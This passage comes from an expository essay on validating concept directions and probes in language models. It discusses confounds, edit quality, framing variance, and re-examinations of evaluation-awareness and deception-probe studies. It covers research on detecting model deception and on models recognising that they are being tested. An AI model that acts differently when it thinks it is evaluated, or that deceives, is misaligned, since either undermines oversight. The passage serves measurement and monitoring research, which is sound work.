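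Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep the rest, which produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority label matched the goal of the edit. This shows that the intended opinion changed, but it doesn't rule out other changes, and many of the edits rewrote much of the review.

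In Klein's first setting, the target is the opinion of the service in these reviews and the confound is the opinion of the food. The second uses short biographies, with occupation (surgeon or nurse) as the target and gender as the confound. The other two use Amazon reviews with negative sentiment as the target. Their confounds are negation (words such as "not" and "never") and first-person wording (such as "I" and "my"). The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the edits for the last three settings, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails" and "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

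Klein computed the scores from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it activations, averaged over the tokens of each text. At each of seven layers, he used the difference of means, five logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights, and four versions of partial least squares, which combines a few directions that vary with the label. These ten methods at seven layers give 70 ways of computing a score, which he calls extractors, and none of them uses labels for the confound.

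The table shows the results when the target and confound agreed in 90% of the training texts. It covers only extractors whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best extractor's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and confound | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent extractors | Their sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
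| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

On the biographies, AUROC gives a researcher no reason to prefer any of the 65 equivalent extractors on Qwen. Yet changing the subject's gender moves the occupation score by 9% of the gap between surgeons and nurses with one of them, and by 42% with another. The correlation between gender and occupation in the training set is also realistic, since 85% of the surgeons in the original data are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

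AUROC doesn't reliably indicate which extractors are more sensitive to the confound. Among extractors within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 (restaurant reviews on Gemma) to +0.38 (biographies on Gemma). Extractors with higher AUROC therefore tended to depend less on the confound for the reviews but more for the biographies. These correlations are rough because many of the extractors differ in only one setting, but the change of sign is enough to rule out AUROC as a general guide to sensitivity.

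Editing the target attribute didn't separate good extractors from bad ones either. In the restaurant reviews, every extractor with an AUROC near the best responded about as much as it should when the opinion of the service changed, with its score moving by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap. But the same extractors' sensitivity to the opinion of the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

### The training data or the model

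An extractor might depend on a confound because its training data link the confound to the target, or because the model itself does. The two Amazon settings help separate these explanations. In the original data, 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones contain a negation, while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). A model that has learned how people write reviews would therefore likely link negative sentiment with negation, but not with the first person.

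Klein gave both confounds, first-person wording and negation, the same 90% correlation in training. The median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation, so the extractors readily learned a link that existed only in their training sample.

The difference between the two confounds is smaller than it looks, because the negation edits also change the strength of the opinion. Changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation, which should lower the score for negative sentiment, but it also makes the opinion harsher, which raises the score. With uncorrelated training data, removing a negation therefore raised the score slightly, by 0.06 to 0.07 of the gap. Switching to correlated data increased the sensitivity to negation by 0.09 to 0.11 and the sensitivity to first-person wording by 0.11 to 0.16.

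With uncorrelated data, the net shift was within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews. On the restaurant reviews it was smaller than before but still reached 0.28 on Qwen. This remaining shift comes from the overlap between the food and service directions described earlier. Klein used the geometry of the two directions to predict how far a food edit would move a difference-of-means score, and the predictions were off by 0.11 on average.

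The average also understates how much individual scores moved on these reviews. For the median extractor on Qwen, a food edit shifted the service score by 0.25 of the gap when the sign was ignored, but the net shift was only 0.07 because the edits raised some scores and lowered others. Placebo edits produced shifts of 0.06, but they change only a few words and the crowdworkers often rewrote much more, so some of the difference may come from the amount of new text.

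### Choosing on conflict cases, and erasing the confound

A researcher with labels for the confound can choose a better extractor without writing any edits. Klein chose the extractor with the highest AUROC on conflict cases, such as reviews that praise the food and criticise the service, instead of the one with the highest AUROC on ordinary held-out texts.

He also trained erased probes, which are logistic regressions trained after projecting the confound's direction out of the activations. He estimated that direction by comparing reviews within each class, for example good-food and bad-food reviews with the same opinion of the service. This keeps the service direction out of the estimate and so avoids the risk that projection carried in the formality example.

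The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen extractor, averaged over three training samples with a 90% correlation.

| Target and confound | Model | Highest AUROC | Best on conflict cases | Same, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
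| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Choosing probes on conflict cases removed most of the dependence on gender and lowered the average AUROC only slightly, by at most 0.012, or at most 0.007 when erased probes were available. The results for food are less satisfying. Even the erased probe's score on Qwen moves a third of the way to the other class when only the food changes. This may be partly because only a tenth of the training texts are conflict cases, which makes the estimate of the food direction noisy.

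A direction can succeed on conflict cases without measuring service. A score that measured only bad food would rank these reviews perfectly, because their service is good exactly when their food is bad. Editing only the food would reveal the problem, since the score would change while the service stayed the same.

### How clean the edits are

An edit tests only one confound if it changes only that confound. Klein had two model judges, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model, compare each text with its rewrite, without telling them which was the original or what was supposed to change. He kept a pair only if both judges found that the rewrite was still fluent, left the target unchanged and made no other major change in meaning. Both judges also had to find that the confound had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where he checked this with a word list. The judges accepted 93% of the gender edits,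 68% of the first-person edits, 58% of the negation edits and 41% of the food edits.

For the restaurant reviews, the judges can be checked against human labels. The 529 pairs checked included all 89 in which the intended opinion had not changed, and the judges rejected 84% of these failed edits. According to the human labels, 94% of the pairs the judges accepted were correct, but the judges also rejected half of the correct pairs. The accepted pairs may therefore be an unrepresentative sample.

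Klein also planted errors in edits that both judges had already accepted, 50 of each type in each setting. Both judges accepted 6 to 8% of the reversed opinions, at most 10% of the garbled sentences, and 18% of the biographies with mixed gender cues, in which one gendered word had been changed back. They also accepted 52 to 88% of small factual changes, which the rules allow. On its own, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58 to 68% of edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. It had also written most of the edits it was judging, so the check on strength depends mainly on the Qwen judge.

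Agreement between the two judges was poor to moderate, mostly because the Qwen judge was much stricter. Cohen's kappa was 0.55 on the gender edits, 0.18 on the negation edits and as low as 0.06 on some placebos. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, later read 100 of the accepted Amazon edits. They rated 12 to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, often because the edit had replaced a strong phrase with a weaker one, such as "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary".

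These faults affect the size of the results more than the ranking of the extractors. The ranking was nearly the same whether Klein used all the edits or only those that one judge accepted. Filtering the edits changed the size substantially only for the restaurant reviews, where the sensitivity of extractors near the best AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and from 0.41 to 1.15 on all of them. I would trust the finding that equally accurate extractors differ widely in sensitivity, but treat any single sensitivity value on these reviews as approximate.

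Placebo edits are also useful outside work on concept directions. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests whether changing the name in a case file changes a model's decisions. To measure how often decisions change for no good reason, it uses 300 placebo pairs that differ only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of the decisions flip. Name changes count as evidence of bias only if they flip decisions at a rate well above that.

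Placebos measure the noise from rewording but don't remove a side effect that occurs in every edit. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) remove such a side effect by rewriting twice. They study reward models, which score responses to help train language models. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, although it was instructed to change nothing else.

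One of these reviews scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after a rewrite that removed both its typos and its opening vowel. Comparing those scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives the expected vowel effect of zero. Over many reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the number of typos grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

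The same correction would work for a concept score if the side effects add to the score and don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos meets the second condition, but the negation edits probably don't, because removing a negation tends to sharpen an opinion and adding one tends to soften it. The two rewrites would therefore still differ in strength.

Some attributes can't be edited alone. Klein tried a fifth setting, in which the target was whether a comment is toxic and the confound was whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. The judges rejected most of the edits that swapped in another group, because the swap often changed the comment's claim. For example, if a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, making the couple straight changes the accusation.

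Each experiment also tests only the confound it edits. An extractor that is unaffected by changes to the food may still respond to the noise level or the review's length, and detecting that would require further edits.

### The same word in a different role

When a concept depends on a particular word, that word is a confound that ordinary editing can't remove, because changing the word also changes the concept. The "happy" and "sad" templates had this problem. The alternative is to keep the word and change its role in the prompt.

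Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, does this with Python code. The word "for" starts a loop in one set of prompts, while in the other it appears inside a string, a comment, a name or a comprehension (a compact way of building a list). Wilam measures individual neurons, the units inside each layer that help compute what the layer adds to the residual stream. He averages each neuron's activation at the token "for" within each set and subtracts one average from the other, which removes whatever the token contributes regardless of its role. He then divides the difference by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code.

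Wilam's second set removes the word's own contribution from the contrast. This differs from the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task as giving each word a random label and measuring how well a probe can learn these labels. A probe that does well on it could be succeeding on the real task by memorising words.

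Text that looks the same to a reader must also produce the same token for the model. Wilam built sets of 720 prompts for 188 elements of Python and drew each set twice to measure the noise. He excluded 19 cases in which the tokenizer too often split or merged the text differently.

He then compared the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to each role in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for code. The top neurons for "for" in a loop and for "for" in a comprehension overlapped by 25 to 27%. Two random sets would overlap by 5%, and two independent draws of the loop prompts overlapped by 87%. The two uses of "if" gave a similar result. A response to the word alone would cancel in the subtraction, so the model is responding to more than the word.

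The role alone doesn't explain the response either. An indented "for" and an unindented one both start a loop, but they are different tokens for this model, and their top neurons overlapped by only 49%, compared with about 84% for repeated draws.

The 25 to 27% figure is probably a little low. On average, about a fifth of the second set for a word with two roles shows the word in its other role, so the subtraction also removes part of what the two roles share.

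Even when both prompt sets contain the same token, the surrounding text can still be a confound. Wilam tried to match the other statements near the target word, but the match failed for all eight elements he checked, which included loops and function definitions. For each element, he compared how often particular neighbouring statements appeared in the two sets. The largest difference ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points across the elements, above his planned limit of 15. Correcting for this hardly changed which neurons he identified for the word "for", but it did change those for "with".

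Linear probes also point to the problem. On trained versions of the model, they separated the two sets with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%. But on an untrained model with random weights, they still reached a median of 65%, when chance is 50%. Since the target token is nearly always the same, much of the accuracy above chance must come from the code around it or from its position.

Words with two meanings, such as "bat", allow a similar test in ordinary language. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) finds features for concepts from isolated words and then scores ambiguous words in sentences. In four models, the feature scored a word higher when the sentence used it in the sense that matched the concept in 69 to 83% of cases. Chance would give 50%. The features therefore respond to context as well as to the word. But a sentence about the animal will often mention caves or wings, so a feature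 could pass this test by responding to the sentence's topic instead of the word's meaning.

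## Repeating the measurement with other wordings and empty controls

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is reliable but not valid. A researcher can repeat the measurement of a concept direction with new pairs from the same template or with a new wording of the concept. Pairs from the same template are easier to produce, but they share the original pairs' confounds.

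### Agreement among pairs

The cosine between each pair's difference vector and the mean difference vector shows how well the pairs agree. If the cosines are near 1, every pair moves the activations in nearly the same direction. If they are near 0, the mean describes hardly any of the pairs.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues measured this agreement between pairs for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). They built a vector for each behaviour from 250 multiple-choice questions and steered the model on 500 others. Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way for behaviours whose pairs agreed more. Overall, about a third of the answers moved away from the intended behaviour, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3 to 50%.

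Low agreement is therefore a useful warning, but averaging can hide it, because many pairs together give a stable vector even when they hardly agree. Suppose each difference is a shared vector of length 1 plus unrelated noise of length 3 at right angles to it. A single difference has a cosine of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the shared vector, but the mean of 100 differences has a cosine of 1/√1.09 ≈ 0.96. In a thesis on the same model and data, Braun compared vectors from small samples with the vector from 500 pairs and found that, for most behaviours, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Checking that two halves of a prompt set give similar vectors would therefore catch few of the behaviours that steer badly.

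High agreement does not rule out a confound that every pair shares. In the toy model of deception and formality at $\rho = 1$, every difference is $a + b$ and agreement is perfect. A shared confound can even make a prompt set look better. If every pair in the example above also contains a confound of length 3, orthogonal to everything else, the shared part grows to √10 and the agreement rises from 0.32 to √(10/19) ≈ 0.73, but the cosine between the direction and the concept falls from nearly 1 to 0.32.

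Something similar may have happened in Braun's experiments, which compared seven types of training prompt. Some types put a fixed instruction before every question, either to show the behaviour or to avoid it. When the prompt contained an instruction and no answer, ten pairs were enough to bring the cosine with the full vector above 0.95 for most behaviours. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. Much of the extra agreement could come from the instruction's words, which are the same in every pair, though the instruction may also have evoked the behaviour more uniformly.

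Vectors for the same behaviour also pointed in quite different directions depending on the prompt type, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. This is partly because some prompts ended with an answer letter and others stopped just before it, where the model is performing a different task. These differences could not be detected from the agreement within each prompt type.

### One task in 36 framings

Noël changed only the framing, which is the wording placed around a task to signal the concept, in this case evaluation awareness. Six framings presented the task as part of a test, such as a trial that an oversight team was watching. Six others presented it as ordinary use, such as a private chat or a step in a job that a user had handed over earlier. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary one gives 36 pairs, and the task text inside them was byte-for-byte identical.

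For each model, Noël computed one difference-of-means direction per framing pair and scored it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment. The score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest. Chance is 0 and perfect separation is 0.5, even if the direction ranks all the prompts backwards.

Changing the tasks made almost no difference to the directions. When the framing pair stayed the same, directions built from different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, and a direction built from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in the directions to a part that all the framings share, 40% to the choice of test framing and 32% to the choice of ordinary framing.

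The figure of 0.9995 overstates the agreement because Noël averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. The framing comes before the task and these models process tokens from left to right, so the activations at the framing's tokens are the same whatever task follows, which guarantees some agreement. Reading only the last token removes this effect, and the contrast remained, with cosines of 0.98 within a framing pair and 0.35 between pairs.

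The relationship between the scores and model size also depended on the framing. Noël's main comparison uses four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the scores for the oversight framing against three of the ordinary ones, with the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
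| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size under the first framing but shrinks under the last. The correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across all 36 framing pairs and was positive for 21 of them.

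Four points can easily give a large correlation by chance. Each of the six test framings produced both signs among its six partners, but Noël calculates that this would happen 83% of the time if each sign were a coin flip. Noël therefore recomputed the slopes on separate halves of the scoring prompts. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the shorter halves, so each framing pair produces a consistent pattern over these four models. The pattern may still be unrelated to model size, because a framing could suit one model better than another for other reasons, and a fifth model might break the trend.

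Two other model families gave similar ranges. The correlation ran from −0.622 to +0.999 across six sizes of Qwen3, and from −0.843 to +0.995 across four sizes of OLMo-2. Most framing pairs gave a positive correlation, 67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2, so the sign is not arbitrary. But a study with a single framing pair would still get a negative correlation about a third of the time for Qwen3 and a sixth of the time for OLMo-2.

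The framings in the table are ordinary descriptions of a model in use, and the method gives a researcher no reason to prefer one of them. That is a better answer than Noël's own to anyone who objects that the set is unusually varied. Noël replies that the correlations in two published studies both fall inside this range, but nearly any correlation would fall between −0.99 and +0.94.

### How many framings a comparison needs

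Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with measurements that depend on choices of this kind. Suppose several examiners mark a group of students' essays. If one examiner is uniformly stricter than the rest, that examiner's marks are all lower but the ranking of the students stays the same. If the examiners disagree about which students are best, the ranking depends on who marks the essays, and having the same examiner mark more essays won't change that. In Noël's study, the models correspond to the students, the framing pairs to the examiners, and the scoring prompts to the essays.

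The theory splits the variance of the scores into parts. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ the variance from framings that rank the models differently, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ the same for samples of scoring prompts, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ the remainder. For a study that averages over $k$ framing pairs and $n$ samples of prompts, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mf}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_{res}^2/(kn)}.$$

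A coefficient of 1 means a repeat of the study with new framings and prompts would rank the models the same way, and 0 means the ranking carries no information about the models. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.80.

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the coefficient for one framing pair is 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the same prompts would raise it to 0.541.

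We can use these limits to estimate what a larger study would gain. If we set $\sigma_m^2$ to 1, the limit of 0.021 implies that $\sigma_{mf}^2$ is about 1/0.021 − 1 ≈ 47, and the limit of 0.541 implies that the prompt term is about 0.85. With nine framing pairs, the framing term shrinks to 47/9 ≈ 5.2, so the coefficient is at most 1/(1 + 5.2 + 0.85) ≈ 0.14, even if the remainder is zero. That is about eight times the value for one framing pair, but adding more framings could never raise the coefficient to 0.80, because the prompt term limits it to 0.541.

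Noël nevertheless recommends about nine framing pairs, assuming that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The published scores for these four models span 0.102, whereas their averages over the 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. The assumption is charitable, as Noël says, because the published scores come from a single prompt set, and its wording could explain much of their spread. The OLMo-2 results give the recommendation some independent support. The four OLMo-2 models differ more consistently, with differences between them accounting for 13.1% of the variance, and the formula gives ten framing pairs without using a figure from elsewhere.

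I would treat nine as a rough minimum. The main estimates come from only four models in one family, so the variance between models is very uncertain. Noël's 36 pairs also reuse the same twelve framings, so they contain less information than 36 separately written pairs. When the analysis accounts for this reuse, 56 test framings are needed. The coefficient for one framing pair was 0.067 on Qwen3 and 0.263 on OLMo-2, so the exact numbers don't carry over between families, although framings mattered more than scoring prompts in all three families.

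A simpler calculation, which needs no variance components, uses the same scores to rank the four models under each of the 36 framing pairs and measures how well the rankings agree. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.066.

A published method can leave choices open in the scoring code as well as in the wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring code that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to skip tokens that contain only whitespace. When Noël added these versions to the analysis, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, a change in a file's line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

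### Directions with no content

A score also needs a baseline. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the control task mentioned earlier, which labels every word in the vocabulary with a random part of speech. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

A linear probe and a small neural network predicted the real parts of speech from activations of ELMo, an early language model, with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network could have memorised most of the real task as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents grammar.

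The size of this gap depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so the control score partly reflects how easily a word can be identified from the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that giving each word a random label makes an unnatural task, because real words can change part of speech with context.

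High selectivity is evidence that a probe hasn't just memorised its labels, but it doesn't rule out a confound. If every deceptive text is formal, a probe for formality does very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but in this case they might encode only formality.

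A difference of means can't memorise the prompts it is scored on, because the researcher computes it from other texts. The risk is that almost any direction would get a good score. Noël's control direction keeps the pairs and the whole procedure but flips the sign of each pair's difference at random:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two texts in pair $i$. Half the pairs now point towards the concept and half away from it, so the concept largely cancels. Repeating this 200 times shows what score the procedure gives when the labels are unrelated to the concept.

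Noël applied the control to a prompt set released with an earlier study by Archit Manek, which reported scores for the same four Qwen2.5 models. The released code contains two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. Across the eight combinations of model and layout, the control directions averaged 70 to 116% of the published score. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the control directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. No model scored two standard deviations above its controls with both layouts. One did so with only the first layout, and two did so with only the second.

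The controls do so well partly because of the scoring prompts. The "testing" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are requests from real users, much like the two kinds of prompt that Devbunova separated. A bag-of-words classifier told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choices" for testing and "write" and "message" for deployment. The two kinds of prompt differ along many directions in the activations, so an arbitrary direction usually captures some of the difference. At a single layer, arbitrary directions averaged an AUROC of 0.599, and choosing the best of 24 or more layers raises that figure.

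A direction that scores no better than the controls may still contain information about evaluation, but this score can't show that it does. The classifier's score of 0.993 can't be fairly compared with the directions' scores because the classifier was trained on the labels used for scoring.

Flipping signs works as a control only if the pairs' differences vary somewhat in direction. If every pair had the same difference $v$, the flipped average would be a multiple of $v$, and the score would be unchanged because it doesn't depend on length or sign. More generally, a typical flipped direction has about the same cosine with the real direction as a single pair does. In Manek's set that cosine is 0.138, so the controls contain little of the concept. For Noël's own framings, where a single task gives a cosine of 0.99, flipping signs pair by pair would be useless, and a researcher would need another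 control, such as random vectors.

### Two published results, re-examined

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size across 15 models from four families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The study used the same 400 scoring prompts and the same kind of score, and built its directions from about 200 artificial questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated.

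The correlation between score and size was +0.600. Choosing the best layer inflates every score, and Noël estimates that this inflation makes up 30% of a typical score. But it hardly grows with model size, so subtracting it lowers the correlation only to +0.561. The correlation has not been tested with the sign-flip control, which would require running all 15 models again, or with other wordings, which weakened the results far more in Noël's own experiments.

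The evidence is fairly thin even before any correction. If the 15 models were independent, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.85, but models from the same family aren't independent. Noël also found that two of the released score files appear to have their rows and columns swapped relative to the others. The published result can be reproduced only by reading the files as stored, and the sign of the relationship depends on which version is right. Noël takes no position on which is right and has contacted the authors.

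Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the scores followed a different pattern, which they linked to reports that these models had been trained on benchmark data. Noël points out that the effect of such training should appear with any framing. But small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones with only 18 of the 36 framing pairs. The wording alone could have produced the pattern, though this doesn't rule out exposure to the data.

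Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models from three families, including Qwen, and found no steady growth. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as the models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Manek's main claim is that the layer where the AUROC peaks shifts with scale. In Qwen2.5, the peak was about 97% of the way up the 3-billion-parameter model but only 3% of the way up the 32-billion-parameter one.

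The peak layer is hard to locate because the AUROC is nearly the same at many layers. When Noël redrew the scoring prompts at random, the peak layer varied over a range spanning 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the worst. The shift that Manek reports in Qwen2.5 is much larger than 26%, so it could be real. But each family has few models, so one or two unstable peaks could create an apparent trend. Noël concludes that this method can't determine whether the shift is real and suggests reporting how often each layer is the peak.

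A more basic doubt is that Manek's directions score deployment prompts higher than evaluation prompts. The directions point from deployment towards evaluation, but Manek counts deployment as the positive class, so an AUROC above 0.5 means that deployment prompts score higher, and all 11 peak values are above 0.5. Manek warns against reading meaning into the sign, because the directions come from the activation at an answer letter, while the scores average over all the tokens of a prompt. The warning is reasonable, but a measure of evaluation awareness should at least score evaluations higher.

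Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest AUROC of any model, 0.873, but only 51% of its usable answers were correct, and two of the Qwen models with the strongest scores did slightly worse than chance. A model may represent something that it can't report, so this mismatch isn't decisive, but it means the two measures don't together support the label.

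### The choice of instruction pair in deception probes

Deception probes depend just as heavily on wording. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT. As in the Eiffel Tower example, the model received an honest or a dishonest instruction followed by the same factual statement. They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used, and tested the probes on held-out samples from three deception datasets.

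The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. A researcher who tunes the layer but takes the instruction from an earlier paper is therefore adjusting a detail that affects AUROC far less than the instruction does.

Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs to compare with the usual one, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Sixteen pairs each targeted one kind of deception, such as evasion or forgery, and 34 were different ways of asking for honesty or dishonesty in general. The remaining seven were controls for non-deceptive behaviours, such as joking.

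Across ten datasets of more realistic deception, the usual pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on separate samples, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best targeted pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The usual pair had an AUROC of 0.374 there, which is worse than chance, while a pair about giving convenient answers had 0.697.

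The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers picked the winning pairs on the same data they reported results on. When they picked the best of the 16 targeted pairs on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance. They also wrote a new test set for each kind of deception. The pair written for that kind was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases (3 expected by chance) and beat the usual pair in 12. Matching the instruction to the expected kind of deception therefore seems to help, though not reliably.

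This makes the dependence on wording harder to interpret than in Noël's study. Noël's framings were all supposed to signal the same concept, so a large effect of framing is a fault in the measurement. Evasion and forgery are different behaviours, so their directions should differ. The 70.6% combines these differences with the effects of rewording, and separating the two would require analysing the 34 general pairs alone.

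Natarajan and colleagues find that changing the instruction affects the probes a great deal, while changing the facts hardly affects them. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but a probe that had learned only to recognise the words of the instruction would show the same pattern.

The seven control pairs are a more direct test of this because, unlike a direction made by flipping signs, each pair still contains two coherent and opposite instructions. We can therefore see how a probe behaves when it has learned to recognise an instruction that isn't about deception. The scores from these probes clustered separately from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes respond to more than just some unusual instruction. They could still be responding to an instruction to say something untrue, which the deceptive prompts often contain but a prompt about joking doesn't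 have to.

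## Tests on texts unlike the original pairs

A concept direction should still work on texts that contain the concept but none of the wording used to build it. In a transfer test, a researcher builds a direction from one kind of text and uses it to score another kind. In a graded-response test, the researcher varies how strongly the concept is present and checks that the score changes accordingly.

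Both tests are better at showing that a direction contains the concept than at showing that it contains nothing else. In the toy model of deception and formality, suppose that all the new texts are informal. A direction that represents only formality gives them all the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The mixed direction $a + 0.8b$ gives the honest texts 0 and the deceptive ones 1, so its AUROC is 1, even though making a text formal would add 0.8 × 1.5² = 1.8 to its score, since $b$ has length 1.5. Removing a cue can therefore reveal that a direction depends entirely on that cue. Detecting partial dependence requires new texts in which the cue varies, ideally in the opposite direction from the concept.

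### Emotion vectors from stories that avoid the word

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the feeling came across.

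The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, at a layer about two thirds of the way up the model. An emotion's vector is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so topic cancels out in the subtraction. This method also avoids having to choose an opposite for each emotion.

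The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce these responses, the researchers ran the model on emotionless dialogues about topics such as programming and history. They found the principal components that explain half the variance in those activations and projected them out of the vectors. The method needs no labels for the confounds, because anything that varies a lot in text without emotion is unlikely to be emotion. The projection made the scores fluctuate less from token to token, but the original vectors gave the same qualitative results. It can't remove a confound that varies only in stories, and the researchers expect that some confounds remain.

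The published sample stories suggest that these could be stock gestures, which the model used in place of the banned words. In two of the five "nervous" stories, someone wipes their palms on their jeans, and in two of the five "surprised" stories, a jaw goes slack.

Still, the vectors are linked to words that the stories avoided. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix shows which next tokens the vector makes more likely. For the "desperate" vector, the top five include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". "Bankrupt" may reflect another confound, since two of the five sample stories for "desperate" involve money trouble.

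### Situations that imply an emotion

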